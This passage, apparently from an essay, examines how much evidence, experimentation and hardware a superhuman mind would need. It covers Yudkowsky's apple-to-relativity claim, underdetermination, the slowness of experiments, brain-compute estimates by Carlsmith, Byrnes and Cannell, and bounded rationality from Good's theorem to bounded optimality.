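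A critic answered with the example of a megabyte of sensor readings from a machine. Ordinary compression software would find plenty of structure in it, but you couldn't tell from that structure whether a group of four bytes was a temperature, a distance or two separate readings stored together, or which calibration table turned the raw number into degrees. The alien's method works well for geometry, because a scene's geometry largely determines the pattern of the pixels, but much less well for causes outside the frame, such as a planet pulling on an apple.

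Some defenders of Yudkowsky argued that a few images should contain more than enough data to identify the laws of physics, since the images contain megabytes and they thought the laws would take less than a kilobyte to write down. The counter-argument was that a program that outputs the picture must also specify a camera, an Earth-sized planet and the fact that this planet has apples, all of which could take far more bits than the physics. Since Solomonoff's prior penalises all bits equally, the best program might even use more complicated laws if they shortened the rest of the program enough. A defender replied that a thousand such facts, each about as long as Newton's laws, would still fit into a few megabytes, and that a gigabyte of video would plausibly be enough if a picture wasn't.

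Even if these estimates are all correct, they don't settle the question, because the size of a file doesn't measure how much evidence it contains. If steady acceleration, Newton's theory and Einstein's theory all predict the same pixels, even a gigabyte of video contains none of the few hundred bits of evidence needed to single out relativity.

The remaining defence is that Yudkowsky claimed very little. He wrote only that relativity would be under consideration, and a superintelligence could consider vastly more hypotheses than the three or four a person can keep in mind. This is probably the fairest reading, and most of the rebuttal doesn't refute it. However, it moves the difficulty from evidence to computation. About 10¹⁵⁰ programs are 500 bits long, so no physical machine could find a 500-bit theory by checking them one by one. A superintelligence would have to build up the mathematics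 step by step, as Riemann did, and then have some reason to connect curved space with apples.

### Theories that fit equally well

The spaceship and the unseen planet are a case of underdetermination. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that physicists never test a hypothesis alone, which is one reason such cases keep arising. In the earlier prediction that two apples will attract each other, a video of them falling in parallel refutes only a combination of assumptions, namely that masses attract, that the attraction is strong enough to see, that the camera is sharp enough and that no wind interferes. Logic doesn't determine which of these to give up. The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine went further in 1951 and argued that people can hold on to any statement, whatever the evidence, if they change their other beliefs drastically enough.

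One way thinking can help is by ranking rival theories, since a theory that needs an extra assumption to fit each observation takes more bits to state. A commenter on the apple essay mentioned Gottfried Leibniz, who attacked Newton's idea of absolute space some two centuries before Einstein, without new data. If absolute position were real, a full description of the universe would have to include where everything sits in absolute space, and that extra information would never help anyone predict anything. This is a good example of pure reasoning, but Leibniz had Newton's finished theory to criticise, which is much more to work from than three frames.

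Ranking hypotheses gives only their relative probabilities, and the most probable one can still be false. Simplicity also gives limited guidance. Several commenters pointed out that an inverse-square law is natural in three dimensions, because an influence spreading from a point covers a sphere whose area grows with the square of the distance. titotal accepted that such a law would be worth considering, but asked what evidence the machine would have that gravity varies with distance at all.

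A reasoner can also look for an observation that the rival explanations predict differently. On a planet the size of Earth, two plumb lines hung 100 metres apart point to the planet's centre, so they lean towards each other by about three arcseconds. On a steadily accelerating spaceship they hang parallel. A mind could invent this test without having seen a plumb line, but it couldn't know the result until someone had hung the lines and measured them.

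The experiments that separate theories can be hard to build. To measure the gravitational attraction between lead balls in the 1790s, Henry Cavendish needed balls weighing about 160 kilograms, a very delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts. As titotal remarks, "this type of experiment cannot be conducted by accident", so a mind that only watches the world may never see the observation that would separate its theories. If two theories predict the same result for every possible observation, no experiment can separate them. Philosophers dispute how often that happens, but when it does, even the most intelligent mind could choose between the theories only by their simplicity, as people do.

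### Experiments take time

A mind that has worked out exactly which experiment it needs still has to wait for the result. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, made this point in *Thinkism*, a 2008 post on the blog The Technium. "Thinkism" is his word for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He imagines that a machine smarter than any human appears on 12 February 2045, the 97th birthday of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, and argues that "not much" happens the next day. Enthusiasts, by contrast, expected such a machine to work out within hours how proteins fold, order some custom-made ones by email and have the parts for a microscopic factory by courier two days later.

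His main example is ageing. He argues that nobody could discover how cells age just by reading and thinking about all the existing papers, because the papers don't contain enough of the right data. Collecting more data takes days, months or years, since a cell's metabolism runs at its own pace. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Simulations can run faster than the cells they model, but researchers have to check them against real cells in real time.

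Kelly makes two objections here. The first is that the existing papers lack the data, which would be an information limit and would count against anyone who thinks reasoning could replace the missing experiments. The second is that experiments are slow, which limits how soon a mind can know something but doesn't affect how many observations it needs. A machine that cured ageing with five experiments, each lasting ten years, would be slow, but it would strongly support the claim that a more capable mind needs less evidence. The first objection is also an empirical guess about each field. Programs have since learned to predict the structures of most proteins from data that laboratories had already collected, so in that field the records contained more than people had got out of them.

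Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a broader version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to take decades to transform the economy because there are limits on how fast methods can be invented, turned into products and adopted. Much of their argument concerns institutions and habits, which have little to do with how much a mind can infer from an observation.

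Narayanan makes the argument that does bear on inference in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Ajeya Cotra, who researches risks from advanced AI. He thinks an AI system will often have to learn a job's unusual cases by doing real tasks inside real organisations. The system has to wait for those cases to occur, and people may not want it tested on them in the meantime. Cotra asked whether a system could learn mostly from games, code and simulations and carry its skills over. Narayanan agreed that this would count against his view, as would a truly convincing simulation. But simulations have the same weakness as the computer-generated apple, from which nobody could discover gravity because its makers hadn't put gravity in.

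Fields also differ in how long a check takes. Dasey, in *AI Acceleration Has Natural Speed Bumps*, makes an exception for mathematics and computer science, where a program can verify a proof at once, whereas someone has to make a new material to find out how strong it is. Medicine is the usual example of a slow field, but some of its delays come from rules that people could change. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe the familiar argument that AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years because of regulation and the risk to patients. They think the argument identifies the bottleneck correctly but that people stop there too soon, and they ask whether testing itself could be faster, for instance by doing more of it in computer simulation.

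### Choosing better experiments

A more capable mind might also need fewer experiments because it would choose them better. Laboratories can sometimes halve the candidates with every test. Suppose exactly one of 1,024 samples is contaminated, and a culture takes three days to show it. A technician could prepare a separate dish for each sample, but a cleverer one would number the samples in binary, using ten digits, and prepare only ten dishes. The first dish would contain a drop of every sample whose first digit is 1, the second a drop of every sample whose second digit is 1, and so on. After three days, reading each contaminated dish as a 1 and each clean dish as a 0 would give the number of the contaminated sample.

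Good design has cut the number of dishes from 1,024 to ten, which is the kind of saving the evidence claim predicts. It hasn't saved any time compared with a laboratory that can run all 1,024 dishes at once, and no design can get the answer in less than three days if the culture takes that long to grow. Nor can any design use fewer than ten dishes, because nine yes-or-no results can distinguish at most 512 possibilities and there are 1,024.

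Neither titotal nor Kelly denies that better minds would speed science up. titotal expects that an AI could have found the laws of physics far faster than people did from the same information, provided someone ran the experiments. It is still unclear how much better than people a machine could be at choosing those experiments. Kapoor and colleagues report that expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced in a test of open-ended research. This suggests that those agents were not yet better experimenters than people, but it is weak evidence about what a better mind could do.

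In noisy fields, the choice of what to measure can matter more than anything else. Suppose 10% of patients with a disease die within a year, and a new drug would reduce that to 8%. If the drug works, each patient who takes it provides on average only about 0.0034 bits of evidence that it does, because most patients would have survived anyway. Getting ten bits, enough to multiply the odds by about a thousand, takes roughly 2,900 patients, and a more intelligent analysis of the same deaths can't reduce that number. But suppose someone thinks of a blood test that comes back positive in 80% of patients if the drug works and in 50% if it doesn't. Each patient then provides on average about 0.28 bits, and about 36 patients are enough. The test is only that useful if it predicts who will survive, and checking that requires following many patients until some of them die.

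## Whether a mind could surpass people on less hardware than a brain

A mind might need only a very small machine to do all its thinking, even if it must wait three days for a culture to grow. People who accept that a mind could surpass humans on less hardware than a brain disagree widely about how small the machine could be. Their proposals range from a chip that performs fewer than two million additions per second to a graphics card that performs about 83 trillion operations per second.

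### From a 1982 chip to a gaming computer

Yudkowsky makes the boldest version of this claim. In a 2021 conversation, Ngo asked him how much improvement people could get out of existing hardware by working only on algorithms. Yudkowsky answered that a superintelligence could "probably do human-equivalent human-speed general intelligence on a 286", a chip that Intel brought out in 1982, though he didn't know whether the resulting mind would have worse fine motor control. He claimed less for human engineers, saying he wouldn't be surprised if their best efforts levelled off at a human-level mind on a home computer from 1995, and that getting close to that might take them a hundred or a thousand years.

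Byrnes knows of no written argument for either claim, but he found a comment against the first, on the grounds that a 286 is too slow to process video. Filtering a single image shows how slow it is. A fast 286 runs at 12.5 million clock cycles a second and needs 13 cycles to multiply and 7 to add. A simple image filter combines each pixel with its eight neighbours, which takes nine multiplications and nine additions, or 180 cycles. A small black-and-white picture of 320 by 240 pixels has 76,800 pixels, so filtering it once takes 1.1 seconds. A ball thrown from across the room would land before the chip had filtered a second picture.

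An engineer who had worked with older vision software replied that nobody programs slow machines this way. A program can check one pixel in sixteen until it finds the ball, then look only at the small rectangle around it. Sampling alone would cut the 1.1 seconds to about 0.07. Human eyes do something similar, since they see sharply only in a tiny patch at the centre of view. The objection therefore holds only for a chip that inspects every pixel.

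Memory is a harder problem. A 286 can address at most 16 megabytes, enough for the plain text of about 30 novels. Byrnes suspects that the world is too complicated for a mind to manage with so little stored knowledge, and that the chip is too slow to work out on demand whatever it can't store. The same objection applies to the home computer of 1995, which usually had no more than 16 megabytes of working memory, though its hard disk could hold several hundred. The objection is strong but not conclusive, because nobody has proved how much a human-level mind must know.

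In 2018, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano made a more tentative claim, which Byrnes quotes. He wrote that a computation much smaller than an insect's brain can beat any human at chess, a game that once seemed to draw on all of a player's intelligence. Science makes better use of a human brain than chess does, but he thought nobody knew how much better. He found it "quite conceivable" that a mind only as smart as a crow, if designed for science and engineering, would outcompete people at both by a wide margin.

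Byrnes roughly checked the chess comparison. A neural network for superhuman chess seems to need fewer than 50 million adjustable numbers, whereas a honeybee has about a billion synapses, the connections between nerve cells. These figures compare only size. The chess program may well perform more operations per second than the bee, because it typically runs its network on a great many positions before each move.

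Byrnes's *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* makes the most modest proposal about hardware and gives the most detailed numbers for it. He gives a 75% chance that one high-end gaming PC of January 2023 could run a human-level mind at human speed. He gives an 85% chance that one from 2033 could run such a mind at a fifth of human speed or faster. By "human-level" he means able to do original science as well as John von Neumann, one of the most gifted mathematicians of the twentieth century. He allows engineers about three years to make the software efficient after it becomes widely known how to build such a mind.

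Other forecasters expected the requirement to be much higher. On the prediction site Metaculus, the median estimate from 108 people was 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, or about 3,600 of Byrnes's graphics cards, even though the machine would only have to pass an easier test. Byrnes wonders whether they assumed that algorithms would hardly improve before then.

### Counting the brain's operations

Byrnes starts from the brain because it is a working example. The amount of computation a brain performs must be enough for human-level thought, so it sets an upper bound on what a well-designed mind would need. Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and tried four ways of estimating that amount in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy.

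The method he trusts most counts signals. A nerve cell, or neuron, sends brief electrical pulses called spikes along a branching fibre. Each branch ends at a synapse, where the spike makes the next neuron more or less likely to fire. The main part of the estimate is then a multiplication:

FLOP/s = number of synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per spike at a synapse

| | Carlsmith | Byrnes |
|---|---|---|
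| Synapses | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁴ |
| Spikes per second | 0.1 to 1 | 0.1 to 1, probably nearer 0.1 |
| FLOP per spike at a synapse | 1 to 100 | 1 |
| Total FLOP/s | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ |

One FLOP covers the simplest models of what a spike does to the next neuron, and Carlsmith's upper figure of 100 allows for complications. He separately estimates that each of the brain's 10¹¹ neurons needs 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s to compute whether it fires, which gives the same range. He thinks learning probably fits within that range too, though he is less sure of this. The brain also uses other kinds of chemical and electrical signal, but most are slower, rarer or less precise, so he doubts they add much to the total.

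Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the human brain, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance that a machine would need more than 10²¹. He wasn't trying to find the minimum. Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, his own summary, explains this with the example of a builder who wants to bridge a river with bricks but has only ever seen a steel bridge. The builder can work out how many bricks would be enough to do the job of the steel, but that doesn't show how many fewer a better design would need.

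Carlsmith also tried scaling up from parts of the brain that computers can already imitate. A small image-recognition program uses about 10⁹ FLOP to classify a picture, and people can recognise about ten pictures a second, so matching them takes about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. The visual cortex contains perhaps 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons. Scaling up by neuron count alone would give only 10¹¹ to 10¹² FLOP/s for the whole brain, but the visual cortex does far more than label pictures. Scaling up from networks that predict the retina's output in detail gives much higher figures, between 10¹⁶ and 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Carlsmith understandably gives these estimates less weight, since estimates based on two parts of the same visual system can differ by a factor of a hundred million.

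Byrnes lowers Carlsmith's figures. He traces the estimate of 10¹⁵ synapses partly to an unexplained number in a talk and partly to a calculation that treated every neuron as a well-connected cortical cell. One critic of such low estimates would allow about 1,000 FLOP a second for every synapse, because learning at synapses seems to involve complicated timing. That would bring the total to 10¹⁷ FLOP a second. The critic would accept a much lower figure for a mind that only thinks and doesn't form memories.

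Byrnes relies more on his argument that imitating neurons is an inefficient way to get the results they produce. A laptop can multiply two numbers in a few clock cycles, but simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator as it multiplies them takes thousands of times as much work. In December 2025 he added an example from video games. The Super Nintendo, a console from 1990, ran at about 3 megahertz, yet a programmer struggled to reproduce its behaviour perfectly on a 3-gigahertz PC, which was a thousand times faster. Less exact imitations had run the same games on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s, though they needed patches for particular titles.

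By analogy, Byrnes thinks engineers who understood how the brain learns could run the same method with perhaps a hundredth of the computation needed to simulate the neurons. He says he offers no justification for this figure. By his estimate, that would reduce the requirement to between 10¹¹ and 10¹² FLOP/s, so he considers 10¹⁴, roughly the speed of the gaming card, a very conservative upper bound.

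The console example supports the principle but doesn't show how large the saving would be. Programmers could take shortcuts because they knew what the console's chips were for, and nobody yet knows what most of the cortex is for. But the claim that a mind could do as well as a brain on less hardware depends on this saving or something like it, because without it Byrnes's card only matches the brain.

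Yudkowsky distrusts arguments from the brain's computation, even though low estimates of it would seem to help his case. The roboticist Hans Moravec had earlier estimated it at 10¹³ operations a second, and in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) has an imagined Moravec conclude from this figure that strong AI should arrive around 2010. Yudkowsky told Ngo that people and machines use energy to think in such different ways that the power consumption of one is almost no guide to the other's. He expects the same to be true of computation. This is a good reason not to use the brain's FLOP/s to predict when the first human-level machine will arrive, since the first design may be extremely wasteful. It is a weaker objection to the idea that a good design could manage with as much computation as the brain uses. And if the brain's computation and a machine's really are unrelated, the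 brain also provides no evidence that a mind could run on a 286.

### How much a mind has to remember

A machine with enough FLOP/s may still lack the memory to use them. Carlsmith assumes that the machine has as much memory as it needs, but he mentions a brain simulation that had too little. Its creator, Eugene Izhikevich, could not store 10,000 terabytes of connection strengths, so the program recomputed the wiring at every step.

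At one byte for each synapse, a brain's connections would fill 100 terabytes. Byrnes thinks a mind needs only a tiny fraction of that, and he first put the figure at about 10 gigabytes. He guessed that GPT-3's 175 billion parameters would compress to about 100 gigabytes and that it knew about a hundred times as many facts as any person, so a person's facts would fill about one gigabyte. He reckons that at least a tenth of the cortex stores such knowledge, so the whole cortex would store about 10 gigabytes. As a check, someone who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would also accumulate about 10 gigabytes.

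This comes to about one bit for every thousand synapses, which surprised Byrnes himself. Duplication may partly explain why the figure is so low. The visual cortex is made up of hundreds of thousands of small columns, each of which handles its own part of the scene and apparently has to learn separately how to detect an edge. A computer can learn this once and apply it across the whole scene.

In June 2024 Byrnes raised the estimate to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had supposedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. That might take 3 gigabytes or more, even with good compression. Byrnes kept his 75% figure, saying he had already allowed for some error. But the card has only 24 gigabytes of its own memory, and even if all the knowledge fitted, the card would need a tenth of a second to read through it once, instead of a hundredth.

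His best reply is that a mind seldom needs to search everything it knows. If people searched their whole memory with every thought, they would never need to be reminded of anything. But someone can remember a silly drawing from school, fail to think of it when looking at a painting, and laugh as soon as a friend mentions it.

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, objected that compact memories are slow to use. A small neural network can store a three-dimensional scene in very few numbers, but a program has to use all of them to find the colour of a single point. With a bulky index, the program can find it in a few steps. If the brain uses extra synapses to save computation in this way, then compressing its knowledge to 10 gigabytes would raise the required FLOP/s again.

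Byrnes answered that, if so, the brain should get more thinking out of each operation than GPT-3 does, but by his figures it gets about a tenth as much. He compared one step of GPT-3, which takes about 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP, with a tenth of the cortex working for 0.3 seconds, which takes about 3 × 10¹². Cannell's estimates were closer to 8 × 10¹¹ for the GPT-3 step and between 3 × 10¹¹ and 3 × 10¹² for the brain, which makes the two roughly even. Neither comparison is strong evidence, because nobody knows whether the GPT-3 step and the brain activity involve the same amount of thinking.

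A second correction from June 2024 also affects the claim about evidence. Byrnes now thinks that a learner needs far more memory than its finished knowledge takes up, because it has to keep track of a huge number of unlikely hypotheses in case evidence builds up for one of them. Once it has enough evidence, it can discard the hypotheses that failed and keep a much smaller model of the world. So a mind that gets the most out of every observation may need a large machine while it learns and a small one afterwards. Byrnes wants the mind he describes to keep learning, but he guesses that tracking unlikely hypotheses accounts for less than 1% of the brain's activity.

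### A brain near its physical limits

Cannell argues the opposing case in *Brain Efficiency*, that engineers have little room to improve on the brain's hardware. He starts from the Landauer limit, the least heat a computer must give off to erase one bit of information, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Brains and ordinary chips both erase information constantly, so their power supply limits how much they can compute.

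A brain running on 20 watts could erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. Limits of this kind are one reason Carlsmith doubts that matching the brain could take more than 10²¹ FLOP/s. Cannell thinks the practical limit is much lower. He estimates that real wires lose about the minimum energy per bit for every nanometre a signal travels, so the brain's wiring needs between 0.1 and 1 watt. He adds a similar amount for the arithmetic at the synapses. He assumes the brain runs on about 10 watts, so it would be within about a factor of ten of the best that physics allows for a machine of its size.

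The same reasoning explains why the brain is slow. Neurons fire at most about a thousand times a second, a million times slower than a chip's clock. A brain of the same design running at chip speed would draw about 10 megawatts, and its surface would be hotter than the Sun's.

Byrnes questions how much the Landauer limit can show. A nerve fibre uses energy in proportion to its length to carry a spike, but moving a bit erases nothing, so the limit sets no minimum energy for this. Cannell's figures describe the wires that engineers can realistically build, a standard that is easier to dispute than a law of physics. Hardware can also use energy efficiently and still compute inefficiently. A laptop that simulates a calculator could waste nearly all its operations even if each used as little energy as physics permits.

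Byrnes also doesn't think the energy matters much, since even a mind that used a thousand times as much power as a brain would need only about $2 of electricity an hour. One such mind would be affordable, but 250 million of them, at 20 kilowatts each, would need five terawatts, which is more than the world's electricity output.

Cannell's stronger objection is that the brain's wiring suits the card poorly. He argues that the card reaches full speed only on dense matrix arithmetic, which works on full grids of numbers. Each neuron in the cortex connects to only a small share of the neurons around it, so the card would spend as much time on missing connections as on real ones. In a comment on Byrnes's essay, he estimated that filling in the gaps turns 10¹⁴ real connections into about 10¹⁵ entries. The card would have to process all of them about 100 times a second, whether or not any neurons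 had fired, which comes to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, or about 1,200 times its top speed.

Fetching the data would be a bottleneck too. Cannell estimates that each operation needs about one byte from memory, so even 10¹⁴ operations a second would require fetching data a hundred times faster than the card can.

*Brain Efficiency* estimates that running a mind the size of a human brain would take about 1,000 graphics processors because of the memory required. One processor of 2021 could do as much arithmetic as a brain but had less than a thousandth of the memory needed to store the brain's connections. A thousand processors together would have enough memory, and could do enough arithmetic to run about 1,000 copies of the mind at once. On this estimate, that averages about one processor per mind, as Byrnes supposes, but one processor could not run a mind by itself.

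All of these figures assume that the machine copies the brain's connections, but Byrnes replies that it needn't. For example, the brain may represent a thing by the activity of a random scattering of neurons, while a programmer could give that thing a serial number. Cannell has shown that a gaming card would be bad at simulating a brain, but not that a human-level mind has to simulate one.

### What evolution was selecting for

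Whether a programmer could find a better design than the brain's depends partly on how thoroughly evolution has optimized the brain. Evolution has adjusted nervous systems for hundreds of millions of years, in effect learning from millions of lifetimes. But people have done science for only a few centuries, too short a time for natural selection to have adapted the brain to it.

Vision provides the best evidence that the brain is well designed. Cannell points out that people recognise a scene in a tenth of a second to a second. Since each stage of neural processing takes about ten milliseconds, the brain must do this in between a dozen and a hundred steps. Artificial networks that learn from natural pictures also tend to develop early layers that resemble the first visual area of the cortex. Because evolution and engineers arrived at this solution separately, it is probably hard to improve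 on.

Cannell's footnotes limit his claim to how well the brain performs tasks that mattered to evolution. He concedes that there is a "quite strong" case that the brain is inefficient at multiplying large numbers, and he leaves out the learned methods people use to discover new theories in physics. Those are the tasks at which Christiano's crow is supposed to win, so both could be right, Cannell about the brain's circuits and Christiano about science.

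Byrnes disagrees with both schools. He thinks a small team of programmers could probably reproduce, by trial and error, whatever fine-tuning evolution put into human intelligence. But when people suggest better ways to organise a mind, he usually finds that the brain already works that way or has a better design. Leaving out functions such as smell might halve the computation, and he expects tuning the design for science to save more, though he is unsure how much. Chips might also not need a cerebellum, which contains most of the brain's neurons and which he regards as a massive workaround for slow nerve signals. If he is badly wrong, he thinks the most likely reason is that the brain relies on some principle that saves a great deal of computation, and that researchers never find it and make up for it with brute force.

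In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, Ngo argues that human and chimp brains are too similar, and diverged too recently, for evolution to have produced a radically better algorithm in humans. He thinks chimps already had much of the intelligence needed for technology, but only humans had the small adaptations and rich culture that directed it there. If he is right, a designer who directed a modest mind toward science from the start might not need as much hardware as a human brain. But human brains are also three or four times as large as chimps', so this comparison can't show how much of the difference in ability came from what the intelligence was directed at and how much from size.

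Yudkowsky finds it hard to believe that a mind with a chimp's general intelligence could make discoveries in new areas of science just by being specialised for it, though he allows that a superintelligence could build almost any kind of mind. He told Ngo that humans are barely capable of science, and argued that if less intelligence had been enough, people would have developed the internet with less. Ngo answered that this describes civilisation better than science, because people could improve a spear or a plough by tinkering but could not discover relativity that way.

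Yudkowsky makes the boldest claim about hardware, but he is sceptical of specialisation, which is one of the main routes to it and the one Christiano's crow would use. He expects the savings to come from better general algorithms. His point about timing does suggest that much better scientists than people are possible, since the first species able to do science is unlikely to be the best one imaginable, but it doesn't show that a better scientist could run on less hardware than a brain.

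### Training a mind and running it

All these estimates are for running a mind that is already trained. Training takes more computation than running for both brains and language models. Byrnes estimates that raising a newborn to be a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much computation as one year of that engineer's work. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, has suggested that the same ratio for AI might be several hundred million. If so, the ratio is about seven orders of magnitude lower for brains.

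Much of that ten-million-fold gap comes from extrapolating to future systems. At the pace Byrnes assumed, one step every 0.3 seconds, GPT-3 would use about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in a year. Its training used 3 × 10²³ FLOP, as much as roughly 10,000 years of running. That ratio of training to running is about 500 times the human one. The human figure also leaves out whatever evolution contributed before birth.

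Byrnes has no firm explanation for the rest and attributes it mostly to different algorithms. Others argue that a brain of human size would ideally learn for millions of years, but early humans died of other causes long before then. Byrnes sees some truth in this but doubts it explains most of the difference, partly because people's skills level off well within a lifetime. Much of the dispute is about how much data brains and models learn from.

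The ratio determines who could build a small mind. If the human ratio held for Byrnes's design, 240 gaming cards could do 20 years of learning in a month, provided the work could be split evenly among them. At several hundred million to one, only organisations with enormous computing centres could train such a mind, even if anyone could run it at home.

A machine that did original science at von Neumann's level on one gaming card would settle the main question in favour of the hardware claim. Failing to build one would prove much less, because the right algorithm might exist without anyone having found it. Carlsmith remarks that it is generally easier to show that some amount of computation is enough than to show that it is necessary. Neuroscientists could work out what one small piece of the cortex computes, and programmers could then write the same function directly and count the operations.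 That would replace Byrnes's hundredfold guess with a measurement for that piece. Engineers could also test how far they can shrink a trained model before it loses the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, rather than just forgetting facts. Measured gains from better algorithms show how quickly the computation needed for a given task has been falling, but they do not show where the decline will stop.

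## How the cost of thinking changes what a rational mind should do

A mind on any hardware can do only so much thinking before it has to act. Researchers in bounded rationality therefore treat observations and computation as two scarce resources, to be used where the benefit justifies it. On this view, a mind can reason well without using all of its evidence.

### When evidence is free

Under the standard theory of rational choice, a mind has no reason to ignore evidence that takes no time, effort or money to examine. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that someone who can look at such evidence before deciding should never expect to do worse by looking.

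Suppose a patient has one of two infections, A with a probability of 60% or B with a probability of 40%. Each infection has a drug that cures it but does nothing for the other. A doctor who must choose at once prescribes the drug for A and cures the patient 60% of the time. Now suppose she can first run a free test that identifies the right infection 80% of the time, whichever it is. A result pointing to A raises the probability of A to about 86%, and a result pointing to B raises the probability of B to about 73%. In both cases she does best to follow the test, which lets her cure the patient 80% of the time.

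Even a poor test can't lower her expected success. If it were right only 55% of the time, A would remain the likelier infection after either result. She would prescribe the drug for A regardless and still cure 60%. After any result she can do what she would have done without it, so she changes her choice only when the change looks like an improvement:

average, over the possible results, of the best choice's expected value given that result ≥ expected value of the best choice made without looking

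The two sides are equal only if no result would give her a reason to change her mind.

The idea predates Good. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces it to an unpublished note by the philosopher Frank Ramsey and a neglected 1931 paper by Hosiasson, who asked why people prefer probabilities based on a lot of data.

In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz calls the theorem's conclusion "clearly false" as a general statement about informed decisions. The theorem holds only under certain conditions, one of which is that looking doesn't change the payoffs. If a friend will give you $100 for staying ignorant of the result, you may do better not to look. The gain is also only an expected gain, since the doctor's test will mislead her in one case out of five.

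The most important condition for the evidence claim is that the evidence must be "free" to use as well as to get. The doctor has to work out what each result means and which drug is then best, and Good's proof doesn't count that work. With two infections and one test, it takes a minute of arithmetic, but real problems have many more parts.

### Why exact updating becomes impossible

Forty yes-or-no facts about a patient, such as whether she smokes, has a fever or has pneumonia, can combine in 2⁴⁰ ways, about 1.1 trillion. The most direct way to reason about them is to keep a table with a probability for every combination. When the reasoner learns that the patient has a fever, it crosses out every combination without one. To find the probability of pneumonia, it adds up the probabilities of the remaining combinations that include pneumonia and divides by the total for all that remain.

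At four bytes per entry, this table would take up 4.4 terabytes. Each additional fact doubles its size, so a few dozen more would make it too large for any machine to store.

A belief network replaces the table with a diagram of which facts depend directly on which. If none of the 40 facts depends directly on more than three others, the network needs at most 320 numbers instead of a trillion. But computing an answer from a compact network can still take a long time. In 1990 the computer scientist Gregory Cooper proved that exact inference in arbitrary belief networks is NP-hard, which puts it among a large family of problems for which researchers have found no exact method that is always fast. *A combination of exact algorithms for inference on Bayesian belief networks* says that the worst-case time grows exponentially with the size of the network, though it notes that nobody has proved this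 of NP-hard problems in general.

Some networks are much easier to reason about. If the 40 facts form a chain in which each depends only on the one before, a reasoner can pass the probabilities along the chain with about 160 multiplications. The amount of thinking needed to use a piece of evidence therefore depends on how the facts are connected as well as on how many there are.

A learner that doesn't know how the facts are connected has an even larger problem. Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) note in *One and Done?* that just six variables can have more than three million possible causal structures, and that ten objects can be sorted into groups in over 100,000 ways. A mind can settle for approximate answers, but some critics of Bayesian psychology argue that even an adequate approximation can take too long.

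### From good enough to the best program

Herbert Simon, an economist who helped found AI research, proposed in 1955 that people usually decide how good an option must be, then consider the options one at a time and take the first that is good enough, rather than looking for the best one. He called this satisficing. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, give the example of someone who wants to win at least $5 and has seven gambles to choose from. If every payoff of the second gamble lies between $5.50 and $9.75, the person may take it without looking at the other five.

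Taking the first option that is good enough, known as satisficing, can beat a thorough search. Suppose the flats in a city are spread evenly in quality from 0 to 100, and each viewing takes effort equivalent to 2 points of quality. Someone who views 20 flats and takes the best can expect about 95 points of quality, minus 40 for effort, for a net of 55. Someone who takes the first flat that scores at least 80 will view five on average and can expect 90 points of quality, minus 10 for effort, for a net of 80.

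In this example, 80 is the best threshold. Simon's rule doesn't include a way to choose the threshold, and a satisficer with a bad one may stop far too early or search for years. Good set a more demanding standard in 1971. For each decision, a reasoner with what he called "type II" rationality does exactly the thinking that maximises expected utility, after accounting for the time and other resources the thinking uses. Type I rationality maximises expected utility without accounting for those resources.

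Choosing what to think about also takes thought. A chess player with three minutes left would like to examine only the positions that matter most, but working out which those are may be harder than choosing a move and could use up all the remaining time.

Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), avoid this regress by optimising the program instead of the individual decision. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that the same machine could run would do better, on average, in the same environment. Take a chess computer with 8 megabytes of program memory, or about 67 million bits. It can hold about 2 to the power of 67 million different programs. At least one of them must have the highest expected score in a tournament against grandmasters, and any program with that score is bounded-optimal for the tournament. A program that searched every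 line of play to the end might take 10⁵⁰ times too long and lose every game on the clock, so it would not be bounded-optimal.

Their main example is a machine that sorts mail and must read the address on each letter before the next one arrives. Suppose one method takes five seconds and earns an average reward of 0.5 when it finishes in time, while a more accurate method takes seven seconds and earns 0.7. If the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next ten seconds, the quicker method finishes in time for 50% of letters and earns an average of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 per letter. The slower method finishes in time for only 30% and earns 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so the machine should use the quicker, less accurate method.

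The sorting machine makes none of these calculations while it works, because its designer has already made them. The machine avoids the regress, but the designer still has to search for the best program, which is hard. Russell and Subramanian could prove which program is best for simple sorting machines, but they didn't claim to know the best chess program for an 8-megabyte machine.

Lieder and Griffiths apply the same standard to people. An engineer knows what a machine can do and looks for its best program. A psychologist can observe what people do but has to infer what sort of machine they are. In resource-rational analysis, the researcher describes the problem a mind has to solve, proposes which mental operations are available and what each costs, and derives the strategy that would make the best use of them. The researcher then compares this strategy with people's behaviour and revises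 the assumptions where the two disagree. The best strategy is the one that maximises this quantity:

expected value of the result − expected cost of the time and mental resources used

Like the sorting machine, people don't have to do this subtraction themselves. Lieder and Griffiths think that evolution, childhood and experience have already given most of us workable rules of thumb.

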